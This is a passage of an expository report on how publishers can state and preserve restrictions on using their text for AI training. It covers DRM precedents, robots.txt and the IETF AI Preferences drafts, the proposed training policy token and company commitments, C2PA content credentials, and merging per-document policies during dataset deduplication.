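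The broadcast flag is the closest of the four to a preference signal such as "train-ai=n". It was a digital code in a television signal, and receivers were supposed to detect it and prevent the viewer from redistributing the programme. Few manufacturers would add this feature by choice, because it makes a device less useful than a competitor's, a point Biddle and colleagues make about watermark detectors. So in November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, required the feature in every digital receiver made from 1 July 2005.

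Nine library and consumer groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down eight weeks before that date. In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, Judge Edwards (2005) wrote that Congress had let the FCC regulate receivers while they receive a broadcast, but had given it no power over what people do with the programme afterwards. The flag therefore failed because the FCC lacked legal authority, before anyone could see whether it worked. The court also found a substantial probability that the flag would have blocked a use that the FCC did not dispute was legal. A university library in North Carolina was helping a professor put short television clips on a password-protected site for a Spanish course.

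### One leaked copy supplies everyone

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some buyers of any widely distributed work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy things when it is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link them. It follows that DRM only has to fail once for a work to spread, because people who could never break the protection themselves can download the unprotected copy.

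The chance that a work leaks depends heavily on the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million buyers, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of leaking the work, the chance of a leak is 99.995%. With ten laboratories, each a thousand times more likely to leak it than a buyer, the chance is only about 10%.

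Biddle and colleagues similarly limit their argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they exclude military, industrial and personal secrets. So the argument applies much more to news articles on the open web than to hospital scans that go to a few research teams.

Biddle and colleagues thought DRM's effectiveness depended on how easily leaked copies could spread. Even the best system would be useless if everyone could get every leaked copy instantly, but a weak one would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. The law could push sharing towards such groups. Rights holders had already shut down central music servers and Napster, a file-sharing service whose central index a court could order it to change. Biddle and colleagues still expected sharing to survive among groups of friends, and popular titles to spread quickly because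 the groups' memberships overlapped.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution", a paper by Microsoft employees, gave their industry the unwelcome advice that stronger protection may reduce sales. A protected song costs money and can be used in fewer ways than a free pirated copy, so sellers have to compete on convenience and price. Music sellers eventually did this, and by 2009 Apple was selling songs without DRM.

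### Where DRM still works

DRM came back to music with subscription streaming, and video services, game consoles and companies also rely on it. A streaming app logs in to a customer's account and fetches a key for each film, so the service can refuse further keys when the subscription ends. A console maker controls the hardware, lets it run only approved software, and can ban modified consoles from online play.

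Copy protection on a computer game can preserve revenue by delaying piracy, even if hackers eventually break it. The economist William Volckmann studied games that used the Denuvo protection system, which hackers broke at unpredictable times. According to TechSpot, he found that piracy cut total revenue by about 20% when hackers broke a game's protection soon after launch, and by almost nothing when it held for at least 12 weeks.

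Rights management for company documents, such as Microsoft's Azure Rights Management, works much like the sticky-policy protocol with a trust authority. Suppose a lawyer marks a draft contract "finance team, view only". Her software encrypts the file and stores the policy and an encrypted copy of the key with it. When a colleague opens the file, the service checks his account against the policy and sends him the key with a list of what he may do. His word processor then disables printing and copying. He can still photograph the screen, but the company employs him and can log that he opened the file. It may also be less worried about theft than about a contract sent to the wrong address.

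| System | How the owner keeps some control | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | A server issues keys to paying accounts | Many subscribers leave for pirated copies |
| Game console | The maker controls the hardware and online play | Ordinary players routinely use copied games |
| Computer game | The publisher makes the protection slow to break | Hackers break it in the first weeks of sales |
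| Company documents | Staff log in and are bound by their contracts | A confidential file reaches a competitor |

Most of these systems combine devices that the owner can control or trust, keys issued online, users with known accounts, and contracts or laws that punish evasion. DVD encryption had legal backing, but its keys were stored permanently in players that anonymous people owned. Entertainment companies can tolerate some copying as long as enough people keep paying. A company protecting a secret may not be able to tolerate even one leak, but it has far fewer people to monitor.

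### Published text leaks in the same way

A news article on the open web has less protection than a DVD because the publisher sends it in readable form. Encrypting it would not help for long, because a developer has to decrypt it before training, and sticky policies fail at the same point. Copies also circulate without their restrictions, as the second site's did. A developer needs only one such copy and would remove any duplicates anyway.

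Delaying unauthorized access protects training data less than it protects games. A game earns much of its money in its first weeks, but an article can be useful for training for years, so a developer who fails to get it in time for this year's model can still use it in the next one.

Some developers have used pirated collections directly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a US federal judge held that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit. The authors could not keep their books out of the collections, but they could sue a company that downloaded them.

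Preference signals share the broadcast flag's two weaknesses. A developer who drops every page marked "n" has less data than a rival who ignores the mark, just as a television that obeyed the flag would have done less than one that didn't. Voluntary crawler signals face this problem from the start. A government could require everyone to obey, but the rule-maker would need authority over what companies do with data after they receive it, the kind of authority the FCC lacked.

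Publishers can't assume that the law protecting DRM will help them either. The DMCA protects technical measures that control access, and even weak ones can qualify. But "train-ai=n" doesn't control access, so a developer who ignores it has probably not circumvented anything. A login that restricts access to an article is more likely to qualify.

Automatic enforcement could also block lawful uses of training data, as the flag would have done with the Spanish course. European law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access even when the rightholder has opted out. A loading program that rejects every row marked "n" would prevent a university from mining data the law allows it to mine, unless the program can also consider who is training the model and why.

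Developers would have good reason to refuse enforcement software supplied by data owners. Halderman and Felten trace part of Sony BMG's trouble to the start-ups that made its DRM, which had less reputation to lose than the label and gained from getting their software onto as many computers as possible. A publisher who buys enforcement software from a small vendor could run into the same problem, and the computers at risk would hold a developer's most valuable models. Secure hardware might let both sides check the enforcement program, but it would not settle whose rules the program should enforce.

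The business advice also applies to training data. A publisher who sells an archive restricted by software competes with scraped copies of the same articles. Developers are more likely to pay for accurate dates, corrections, fast delivery and legal certainty, which scraped copies often lack.

### Developers are easier to sue than file sharers, but harder to observe

The comparison with DRM fails because the data goes to different kinds of recipients. The largest models come from a few developers, which are easy to identify and locate and have money. Biddle and colleagues thought companies were much easier to police than the public, because companies mostly try to obey the law, fear lawsuits and can order their own staff to stop. Large training runs also tend to leave code, file lists and logs, which a court can order a developer to produce. Enforcement is harder against someone who adapts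 a downloaded model at home, or against a company beyond the reach of the publisher's courts.

Publishers often can't tell whether a company trained a model on their articles, a problem film studios mostly didn't have. People who shared films with strangers had to offer them where strangers could find them, so the studios' lawyers could find them too, along with the network addresses of the computers they came from. The studios struggled because there were so many people to stop. A newspaper knows which companies to sue, but training takes place inside a company and may leave no public copy of the article. Stronger copy protection would do little to reveal whether a company used an article, so publishers need evidence of use more than they need DRM.

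Biddle and colleagues saw some promise in fingerprinting, which means putting a different watermark in each buyer's copy, as the hospital could do to trace leaked scans. It doesn't rely on devices to enforce restrictions, and the seller can keep the secret needed to read the mark. They also warned that buyers who combine several copies can damage the marks, that a match is only statistical, and that individual copies cost more to distribute. A publisher with ten licensees could probably afford them. Fingerprinting is much less useful for an article that the publisher sends to every visitor, although it might still reveal which licensee leaked an archive.

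Accountability can also work after a leak has made prevention impossible. Once a clean copy of an article is public, nobody can keep it from every developer, but a regulator or court can still ask each developer where it got the article and what it did to check the terms. Unlike a developer who removed the publisher's "n", one who found only the second site's copy may have an honest explanation.

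DRM designers had to assume that some buyers would attack the system, and they put much of their effort into making players hard to tamper with. Nobody attacked anything in the newspaper example, so tamper-resistant software is the wrong remedy. A policy field that survived deduplication would have been enough. A dishonest developer could still delete the field, but would gain little, because one article among billions adds very little to a model. Someone would also have to write code to delete it, which colleagues could see and a court might later ask for.

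## Can a website tell crawlers not to train on its pages?

A policy field in a dataset is useful only if the publisher has stated a policy that the developer's software can read. Web publishers usually state one in their site's robots.txt file, which compliant crawlers read before fetching other pages.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published rules for robots.txt in September 2022. The file is divided into groups, each starting with a "User-Agent" line that names a crawler or uses an asterisk to cover every crawler without its own group. Below that, "Allow" and "Disallow" lines list the paths the crawler may or may not fetch. If several lines match an address, the crawler follows the one with the longest matching path, so "Disallow: /" with "Allow: /sport/" closes a newspaper's whole site except the sports pages. The file can't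 stop a crawler that ignores it, so a publisher who wants to keep such a crawler out has to block its requests at the server or in the network.

### Fetching a page and training on it

Under the 2022 rules, a newspaper that admits search crawlers has no way to tell them not to train on its pages. AI companies have partly addressed this by publishing names that site owners can disallow. For example, a newspaper can disallow OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot and still admit search crawlers.

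Sites can use the name Google-Extended to control what Google does with pages its crawlers collect, but not whether the crawlers fetch them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). Disallowing Google-Extended keeps a site's pages out of training for Google's Gemini models and out of grounding, in which a system looks up web pages and gives them to a model while it answers a question. The site stays in Google Search.

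Both methods require the site owner to know every company's chosen name and to keep the list up to date.

### Three categories of use

Around the start of 2025, the IETF launched a working group, AI Preferences, to develop a common way for publishers to state how they want their pages used. The group has adopted two drafts. Keller and Thomson's vocabulary, last revised in September 2026, defines the uses a publisher can allow or refuse. Illyes and Thomson's draft, last revised in August 2026, defines how to attach a statement to a page.

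The vocabulary has three categories:

- **AI training** means using an item to change the learned parameters of a generative model, which is one that produces text, images or other synthetic content.
- **AI use** means giving an item to a generative model as input, unless the user provided it directly.
- **Search** means selecting items and sending users to them. The results must link to the original location, and any excerpts must help users judge whether an item is relevant.

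For a news article, the definitions work out as follows.

| What a company does with the article | Category |
|---|---|
| Trains the language model behind a chatbot | AI training |
| Looks it up to answer a chatbot user's question | AI use |
| Generates a summary of it above the search results | AI use |
| Lists the headline and a short excerpt with a link | Search |
| Trains a model that only ranks links in a search engine | Search |
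| Trains a spam filter | None |
| Summarises it for a user who pasted in the text | None |

Search takes precedence over the other two categories. A publisher that allows search but refuses AI training still lets a search engine train models on its articles, as long as the engine uses those models only to select and present links. The spam filter falls outside the vocabulary because it doesn't generate content, so a publisher can't refuse that use.

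In a statement, the publisher writes "y" to allow a category of use or "n" to disallow it, and the recipient treats any category left out as unknown. For example, "train-ai=n, search=y" disallows training, allows search and leaves AI use unknown.

Mistakes also produce "unknown", without any warning. A publisher who types "train-ai=no" has stated no preference, because software recognises only "y" and "n". A capital letter in a label, as in "Train-AI=n", invalidates the whole statement, including any correct parts. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a developer should treat an unknown preference. If a developer trains on everything that isn't explicitly refused, a typing error can put an article in the training set.

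The vocabulary also can't express most of the restrictions that owners place on data. It can express a ban on training, but not "non-commercial only", "credit the author" or "delete after three years". Adding a category or a condition requires a new IETF standard, so publishers who want such terms still need a licence or a contract. But a yes-or-no answer is far easier for developers to follow than a page of conditions.

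The group has struggled to agree on even this small vocabulary. The published text carries a warning that none of it reflects the group's consensus. According to Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, by early November 2026 the group was close to settling the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. Members were still arguing about AI use. One open question is whether a user who gives a chatbot a link to an article, rather than its text, has provided the article "directly". The group missed its August 2026 target for sending the attachment draft for approval.

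### A robots.txt file, line by line

Illyes and Thomson give publishers two places for a statement. One is the Content-Usage header, the line that the newspaper's server sent with its article. It covers the content of that one response, so a site can set it page by page. The other is a Content-Usage rule in robots.txt, which can cover a whole site or a path. A newspaper might write this file:

```
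User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y

User-Agent: ExampleBot
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=y
```

An ordinary crawler has no group of its own, so it follows the first one.

| Address | May it fetch the page? | AI training | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| /news/flood | Yes | Disallowed | Allowed |
| /press/new-editor | Yes | Allowed | Unknown |
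| /drafts/budget | No | No preference | No preference |

For the press release, the crawler applies only the rule with the longest matching path. That rule doesn't cover search, so the search permission in the general rule doesn't apply. To allow search there too, the newspaper has to add that permission to the "/press/" line.

The newspaper's robots.txt contains no usage preference for the draft budget story, because Content-Usage rules apply only to pages that crawlers may fetch. If a crawler ignores the "Disallow" line and takes the story anyway, nothing in the file objects to training on it. This could surprise a publisher who assumes that refusing the fetch also refuses every later use. The newspaper can state its preference by also sending the header with the page.

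ExampleBot has its own group, so it ignores the first one. It may fetch everything, including the drafts, and train on all of it. The newspaper presumably intended that, perhaps because ExampleBot's owner pays for a licence. But many sites have written groups for particular crawlers for other reasons, such as keeping one out of a slow part of the site. Those crawlers would miss a "train-ai=n" in the general group, so the site's owner would have to repeat it in every group.

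A crawler follows the robots.txt file in place when it fetches a page, though it may use a stored copy up to 24 hours old. Changes to the file therefore take time to reach crawlers and don't apply to pages they have already collected.

### The policy token

On 30 October 2026 an Anthropic engineer proposed a simpler method in Kevin Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses an ordinary robots.txt group, but the "User-Agent" line contains the name of a purpose instead of a crawler. Kelley calls this name a policy token. The newspaper could refuse training everywhere except on its press releases with three lines:

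```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A company that supports the token looks for this group, whatever its crawler is called, and finds the longest matching path in the usual way. The newspaper doesn't have to list companies or repeat the rule in other groups. A group with an asterisk never matches the token, so a site that already disallows all crawlers still has to add the new group to state a training preference.

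The main advantage of Kelley's method is that existing software can read it. It needs only "User-Agent", "Allow" and "Disallow", which crawlers already understand. "Content-Usage" is a new kind of line, and Google's robots.txt parser drops lines it doesn't recognise, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Kelley's method borrows its definition of training from Keller and Thomson but cannot express a preference about search or AI use.

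Reusing old words makes the rule easy to misread, because "Disallow" in this group means "don't train", not "don't fetch". A crawler that respects the token still requests the page. The headline of TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* describes the token as a way to opt out of scraping, although the article itself explains that it governs use.

### What the four companies promised

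Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft. The same afternoon, Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had started building support, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The companies will start at different times, and the same three lines will have different effects.

| Company | Start | What a training opt-out covers |
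|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training; grounding has a separate setting |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, plus grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |
| Anthropic | No date given | Training, as in Kelley's draft |

According to the announcement quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), Google will treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site also mentions Google-Extended by name. A newspaper that uses the token to refuse training therefore also disappears from Gemini answers that cite web pages. It can stay in those answers by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but then it allows training too. Site owners can opt out of the AI answers inside Google Search separately, through Google's tool for site owners.

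Microsoft lets publishers refuse training and still allow Copilot, its assistant, to cite their articles, as Schwartz (2026) explains in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. A third setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the services it sells to other businesses. Publishers can also set the training preference for a single page. Microsoft will follow that setting over robots.txt even when the page allows training and the site refuses it, whereas the refusal would apply under Keller and Thomson's default rule.

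Publishers could lose existing protections as Microsoft replaces its older tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard all the old tags on that site. A newspaper that has used NoArchive to keep its articles out of AI answers could therefore open them to Copilot if it adds the training token but forgets the new grounding setting, which allows grounding by default. Microsoft will stop honouring the old tags on all sites on 1 March 2027. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use them can record a temporary grounding preference, which lasts until 30 September 2027.

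OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will continue to apply, but it hasn't explained what it will do if the token and a GPTBot rule conflict. Its phrase "foundational generative AI training" might also leave out fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Keller and Thomson's definition would include fine-tuning because it covers any change to a generative model's parameters.

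Publishers who want the token to have exactly one effect will therefore still need separate settings for Google and Microsoft. But the token greatly reduces the work for a small site that just wants to opt out of training. It can also work with companies the publisher doesn't know about, if they choose to support it. As of 10 November, Meta had not committed to supporting it, according to Abu-Fadel.

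### Objections to the token

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and Cooper notes that people submit more than 1,000 a year. But if the largest search and AI companies read the token and site owners start using it, it may become the standard in practice, whatever the working group decides. Abu-Fadel reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called the joint announcement "the antithesis" of the standards process.

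Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site opts out. Formally, a site without the token has stated no preference, but any company that trains on whatever nobody has refused will treat that as permission. A clearer way to opt out doesn't help publishers who think developers should ask first, because the publishers still have to opt out.

Cooper's other main criticism is that the token covers only training. The companies that run almost the entire web search market back it, so they could have offered an equally simple way to state "search: yes; AI training: no". A newspaper can already refuse training and stay in Google Search, but a search preference would still be useful because the working group's definition of search excludes summaries. A publisher who allowed search and refused AI use would be asking for links without AI answers that might replace a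 visit to the site. Publishers can't make that request with Kelley's token, and Cooper notes that the industry's attention has shifted from training to what models do with pages while answering questions.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, raised the most serious objection for this report's running example. He called the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid buying material from third-party scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. A company could obey the newspaper's robots.txt by skipping the original article, then train on the second site's copy from an archive. Bannister still thinks the token is worth using as an additional control. To answer his objection, a company would have to promise to check the preferences recorded for every page it trains on, whoever fetched it. Common Crawl's separate set of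 robots.txt files would make part of that check possible.

Others worry about restrictions on crawling itself. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. People use crawlers to find, preserve and analyse information as well as to collect training data. A usage preference threatens the other uses less than blocking crawlers does, because an archivist can still save a page marked "no training" but not one that the server refuses to send.

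Since the announcements, the working group has also faced arguments about competition law. On 25 November 2026, its chairs ruled that sustained antitrust arguments were out of scope and would lead to moderation (Nottingham, 2026, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*). Participants may briefly state that they can't join a discussion for antitrust reasons, and can take concerns to the IETF's lawyers. The group can still discuss how the token works, but publishers who object to the market power of the companies behind it will have to go to regulators or courts.

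### Adoption and compliance

No robots.txt file published before Kelley's draft contained the token. Website software could greatly affect how quickly it spreads. TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026) reports that Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, can store a licence with each piece of content, but that publishing training preferences is a separate task. If Drupal or a similar program wrote the token by default, many sites would adopt it at once. As with the Czech and Slovak opt-outs, the token would then be weak evidence of what each owner wanted.

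A company can follow the token only if its crawler reads robots.txt. ScalePost, which measures AI traffic, tracked crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on more than 50 publisher properties. Over 30 days, the crawlers made roughly 1 billion requests, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel.

That percentage is small mainly because the crawlers fetch so many pages. It amounts to about 1.5 million requests for robots.txt across 50 properties over 30 days. Each property therefore received an average of about 1,000 requests a day, or 250 from each company. A crawler that stores the file for the permitted 24 hours needs to request it only once a day per site, however many pages it fetches. The average could still hide some crawlers that never request the file, and reading the file doesn't prove that a company follows it.

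Publishers can test compliance with fetching rules much more easily than compliance with usage preferences. If robots.txt closes "/drafts/" to a crawler and the server's log shows the crawler requesting a page there, the newspaper has evidence of a breach, at least when the crawler gives its real name. The log provides no such evidence for "don't train", because a crawler that respects the token can request exactly the same pages as one that ignores it. Keller and Thomson's draft also doesn't specify when a recipient should follow a preference or what might justify ignoring it, so a company can read the preference, decide not to follow it, and still conform to the draft.

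### When the law backs the signal

Keller and Thomson wrote their vocabulary both for countries where a stated preference creates a legal duty and for those where it doesn't. In the European Union, a stated preference can create a legal duty because it can serve as a rightholder's reservation against text and data mining. According to Cooper, the standards working group grew partly out of the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories, which include most of the largest American and European model companies, commit to follow websites' machine-readable preferences.

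In its announcement, Google says its support for the token is consistent with the code, which it says recognises robots.txt as a primary way to state preferences. This could give a line in robots.txt practical force in Europe even if the IETF never approves Kelley's draft. A signatory that announced support for the token and then trained on refused pages would also struggle to argue that it didn't understand the refusal.

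A company that has not built support for a particular signal can more easily defend not following it. Keller and Thomson note that a recipient who doesn't recognise the method used to attach a preference will never learn of the preference. A publisher who wants to rely on a reservation in Europe therefore has good reason to state it in the token, the rules for individual crawlers, and the header, though this creates more chances for the statements to conflict.

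The publisher also may not be the person entitled to reserve the right. Suppose a freelance photographer keeps the copyright in a picture and licenses it to the newspaper. The photographer may want to refuse training when the newspaper allows it, or the reverse. The newspaper's robots.txt shows only that the preference came from its server, and Keller and Thomson warn recipients not to assume anything more about the source. IETF participants could design a method to identify and authenticate the person behind a preference, but neither robots.txt nor the Content-Usage header provides one.

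## Do restrictions survive cleaning, merging and republishing?

A crawler that saves the newspaper's article may save "train-ai=n" with it. But most preprocessing tools work only on the text, so a policy stored elsewhere is lost unless the developers who prepare the data write code to keep it.

### Where preprocessing loses a policy

Text extraction removes the most restrictions, because it discards the server's response headers and usually the page's footer. A publisher might write the restriction into the article itself, but cleaning can remove that too. When Google researchers built C4, a widely used web dataset, in 2019, they deleted every line that contained a phrase such as "terms of use" or "privacy policy", and every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark. The second rule would catch most copyright lines. This filtering made sense, because a language model gains little from reading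 the same notice repeatedly. Even if the restriction survives cleaning, training code treats it as text to predict, not as an instruction.

Format conversion also loses policies, but less visibly. A PDF can hold metadata about its author and terms of use, but a program that converts it to text normally writes out only the words.

Filters remove documents that are in the wrong language or badly written. Developers could apply a policy at the same step by removing every row marked "n". But filtering before deduplication can lose a restriction. Suppose a quality filter rejects the newspaper's original because of a long cookie notice and accepts the second site's cleaner copy. The deduplication software then never compares the two, and the filter has already discarded the publisher's "no" along with the original. To prevent this, a developer has to keep the policies of rejected documents at least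 until deduplication is finished.

Some developers then split long documents into passages. Each passage needs its own copy of the policy or a reference to the document it came from. Splitting could make policies more precise, since a news page may contain an agency report, readers' comments and a freelancer's essay, each with a different owner. But the Content-Usage header covers the whole response, so it can't show which passage a restriction was meant for.

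When developers mix datasets for a training run, they typically list the datasets and the share of each. Anyone who checks the terms at this stage is likely to check one label per dataset. Those labels can conflict. For example, two Creative Commons licences require adaptations to carry the same terms, but one allows commercial use and the other forbids it. No single licence can satisfy both, so a developer who publishes the mixture has to keep the parts separately labelled.

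Synthetic data is the hardest case. Many developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages as cleaner prose or as questions and answers, then train a new model on the result. A rewritten page shares few five-word sequences with the original, so deduplication software won't match the two. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this practice can pass on proprietary material that the first model was unintentionally trained on, and that it adds a second layer of unknown sources.

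The draft AI Preferences vocabulary also leaves a gap for rewriting. Giving the article to a model to rewrite counts as "AI use", which "train-ai=n" doesn't cover. The draft doesn't specify whether training on the rewritten version still counts as using the original. A developer could therefore argue that the newspaper had refused neither step.

### Putting the policy inside the file

The policy for a photograph or video can be stored in the file itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, publishes a standard for Content Credentials. Each credential contains a signed record, called a manifest, with a hash of the file and a list of statements about it, called assertions. The hash reveals changes to the file, and the signature reveals changes to the manifest.

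One of these assertions covers data mining. It can mark an item as allowed, constrained or not allowed for generative models, non-generative models or both, according to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. A separate group, Creator Assertions, defines this assertion, though people often think it is part of C2PA's own standard. After an EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (TDM stands for text and data mining), C2PA (2026) clarified that its specification has no such assertion and that the subject is out of scope, though others may add their own assertions. A program can therefore follow the C2PA standard completely and still ignore an owner's refusal.

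The hash also causes trouble in a training pipeline, because cleaning a file breaks the match just as tampering does. When a developer resizes a photograph, the old manifest no longer matches. To keep the history intact, the developer has to sign a new manifest that lists the old file as an "ingredient". C2PA's guidance describes this for compressed datasets, where the manifest of the unpacked file lists the compressed one. The developer would need to do something similar at every step of the pipeline.

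For whole datasets, the guidance puts the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file, because dataset files have nowhere to embed one. The sidecar gives the dataset's location and a list of addresses and hashes for its contents. For the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo 3 developers kept, the hashes would take up about 310 gigabytes at 32 bytes each, which anyone who already stores the documents could manage. Such a list can show that nobody has altered the dataset since its makers signed it, but it doesn't record the terms of each article unless the articles arrived with their own credentials.

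Plain text is the hardest format because it has no standard place for metadata. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard describes a workaround that uses variation selectors. These are invisible characters that normally choose between two appearances of the character before them, such as the colour and black-and-white versions of an emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write any manifest as a run of invisible characters that people copy along with the article. Each selector takes up three or four bytes, so a 5,000-byte manifest would add nearly 20,000 bytes, several times the length of a typical news article.

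The people who maintain Unicode object to this use. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that it breaks the standard's rules, under which a selector must follow a suitable character. Two months later, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters. They want hidden text to be visible because it can deceive readers or carry secret instructions to an AI model. If software makers followed this advice, an article with an embedded manifest would end in a long row of missing-character boxes. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* included revised rules on these sequences, and the consortium's technical committee has recommended a formal liaison with C2PA.

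C2PA recommends the method only where nothing else is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a program that implements it. For web pages, the standard has a different method that puts the manifest in a script or link element of the HTML, but text extraction normally discards those elements. A cleaning program that strips invisible characters, a sensible precaution against hidden instructions, would also remove the plain-text manifest.

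### Keeping the policy outside the text

A simpler option is to store a policy for each document next to the text, as the German Commons does with licences. The policy can be a column in the dataset or a separate file that lists document identifiers and their terms. C2PA also allows online repositories of manifests for formats such as text. All of these survive cleaning because the cleaning software never touches them. They fail when somebody copies only the text, and tokenising programs commonly read only the text column. If a later developer renumbers the documents, a separate file can also assign the newspaper's refusal to some other article without anyone noticing.

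With a registry, the restriction doesn't have to stay attached to the article. The newspaper computes an identifier from the article's content and registers "no training" under it. A developer who finds the text anywhere can compute the same identifier and look it up. This could reveal the restriction on the second site's copy even if the crawler never visited the newspaper.

However, the identifier has to tolerate small changes such as a new footer, which rules out an ordinary hash. The International Standard Content Code, an ISO standard since 2024, gives similar codes to similar content, but looser matching also produces false matches. Two newspapers that print the same agency report would get nearly the same code, even though they may want different restrictions. Someone also has to check who is entitled to register a work, or a stranger could refuse training on a book whose author wants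 to allow it. The registry also has no effect unless developers consult it.

Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a whole dataset in one machine-readable file that lists its creators, files, columns and licence. Platforms such as Hugging Face generate these descriptions automatically, with almost no effort from dataset makers. But a single licence entry can't represent billions of pages with different terms. A Croissant file can use machine-readable labels to identify a column that holds a policy for each document, if the dataset's makers have kept such a column. A developer who takes a million rows and adds them to another dataset also has to update the other dataset's description, or the terms won't carry over.

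For web text, a policy column in the dataset is probably the best starting point. It needs no new standard, and a registry could fill in policies for copies that arrive without them.

### Merging four copies of one article

Carrying a policy for each document creates a new problem during deduplication, because the copies may have different policies. Suppose a crawl contains four copies of the newspaper's article:

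| Copy | Crawled | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Press-review site | 7 August | Allowed |
| The newspaper | 8 August | Disallowed |
| Partner newspaper | 12 August | Disallowed |
| Second site | 19 August | Unknown |

Under Keller and Thomson's rule, the most restrictive statement applies within each category of use, and "allowed" takes precedence over "unknown". Here two copies disallow training, so training on the merged article is disallowed, whichever copy's text the developer keeps.

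A pipeline that keeps only the first copy and its policy records "allowed", despite the newspaper's refusal, because the crawler visited the press-review site a day earlier. Keeping the latest copy gives "unknown", which many developers would treat as permission. Picking a copy at random would preserve the refusal half the time, or a tenth of the time if there were one marked original and nine unmarked copies.

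The rule takes little computation to apply. It ranks the three values from "unknown" through "allowed" to "disallowed" and keeps the highest one found among the copies. The order of the copies doesn't affect the result, so many machines can merge different groups and combine the results later. Three categories with three possible values each give 27 possible results, so each document's result fits in a single byte.

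The main objection to the rule is that any site that republishes a text can block training on it. If the newspaper allowed training and an unrelated site republished the article with "train-ai=n", the result would be "disallowed". The problem grows with the number of copies. Suppose each site that republishes a text has a 10% chance of refusing training, independently of the others. With 20 copies, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A government press release or an old poem that anyone may use could become off limits just because many sites republish it.

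Keller and Thomson offer the rule for cases where the recipient has no other way to resolve the conflict. Another way is to give priority to the policy of the original page, which many republished pages identify with a "canonical" link. This only works if the pipeline reads the link before it discards the HTML, and a dishonest site can leave the link out. When an article's owner is uncertain, a veto that is sometimes wrong seems better than choosing a policy by crawl date, since most developers can do without one article.

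### Rules for carrying conditions through a workflow

Merging yes-or-no preferences produces another yes-or-no preference. Conditions such as "credit the provider" or "report every use" are more complicated, because processing can remove the reason for them. *Dr.Aid* (Zhao, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that works out which conditions apply to each output of a scientific workflow.

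In their example, a provider shares a dataset with a date-of-birth column. Anyone may use and republish the data, but the provider wants a report whenever someone uses that column. A researcher produces two new datasets from it, one without the column and one that keeps only the year of birth. Dr.Aid handles this with two kinds of rules.

Data rules travel with the dataset and consist of attributes and obligations. Attributes describe facts such as the name of the sensitive column or the address for reports, and obligations refer to those attributes. In this example, the obligation to report depends on the attribute "date of birth".

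**Flow rules** belong to each processing step and describe what it does to the data rules:

1. *Propagate* copies the rules from an input to an output. The researcher's program propagates them to both new datasets.
2. *Delete* removes an attribute, along with every obligation that depends on it. For the dataset without the column, this removes the duty to report.
3. *Edit* changes an attribute. For the other dataset, "date of birth" becomes "year of birth", and the duty to report remains.

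Someone who later combines the two datasets gets the rules of both, without duplicates, so they have to report even if they have never heard of the original provider.

Zhao and colleagues tested Dr.Aid on records from two real research workflows, one tracking cyclones and one modelling an earthquake. It found the expected obligations in both, though it listed the same obligation several times in the cyclone workflow because the work ran in parallel streams. They also tried to express 15 published data policies in Dr.Aid's language. The language covered 90% of the 71 rules that called for some action. Coverage was lowest for the terms of a British database of patient records, where the language covered two of six rules.

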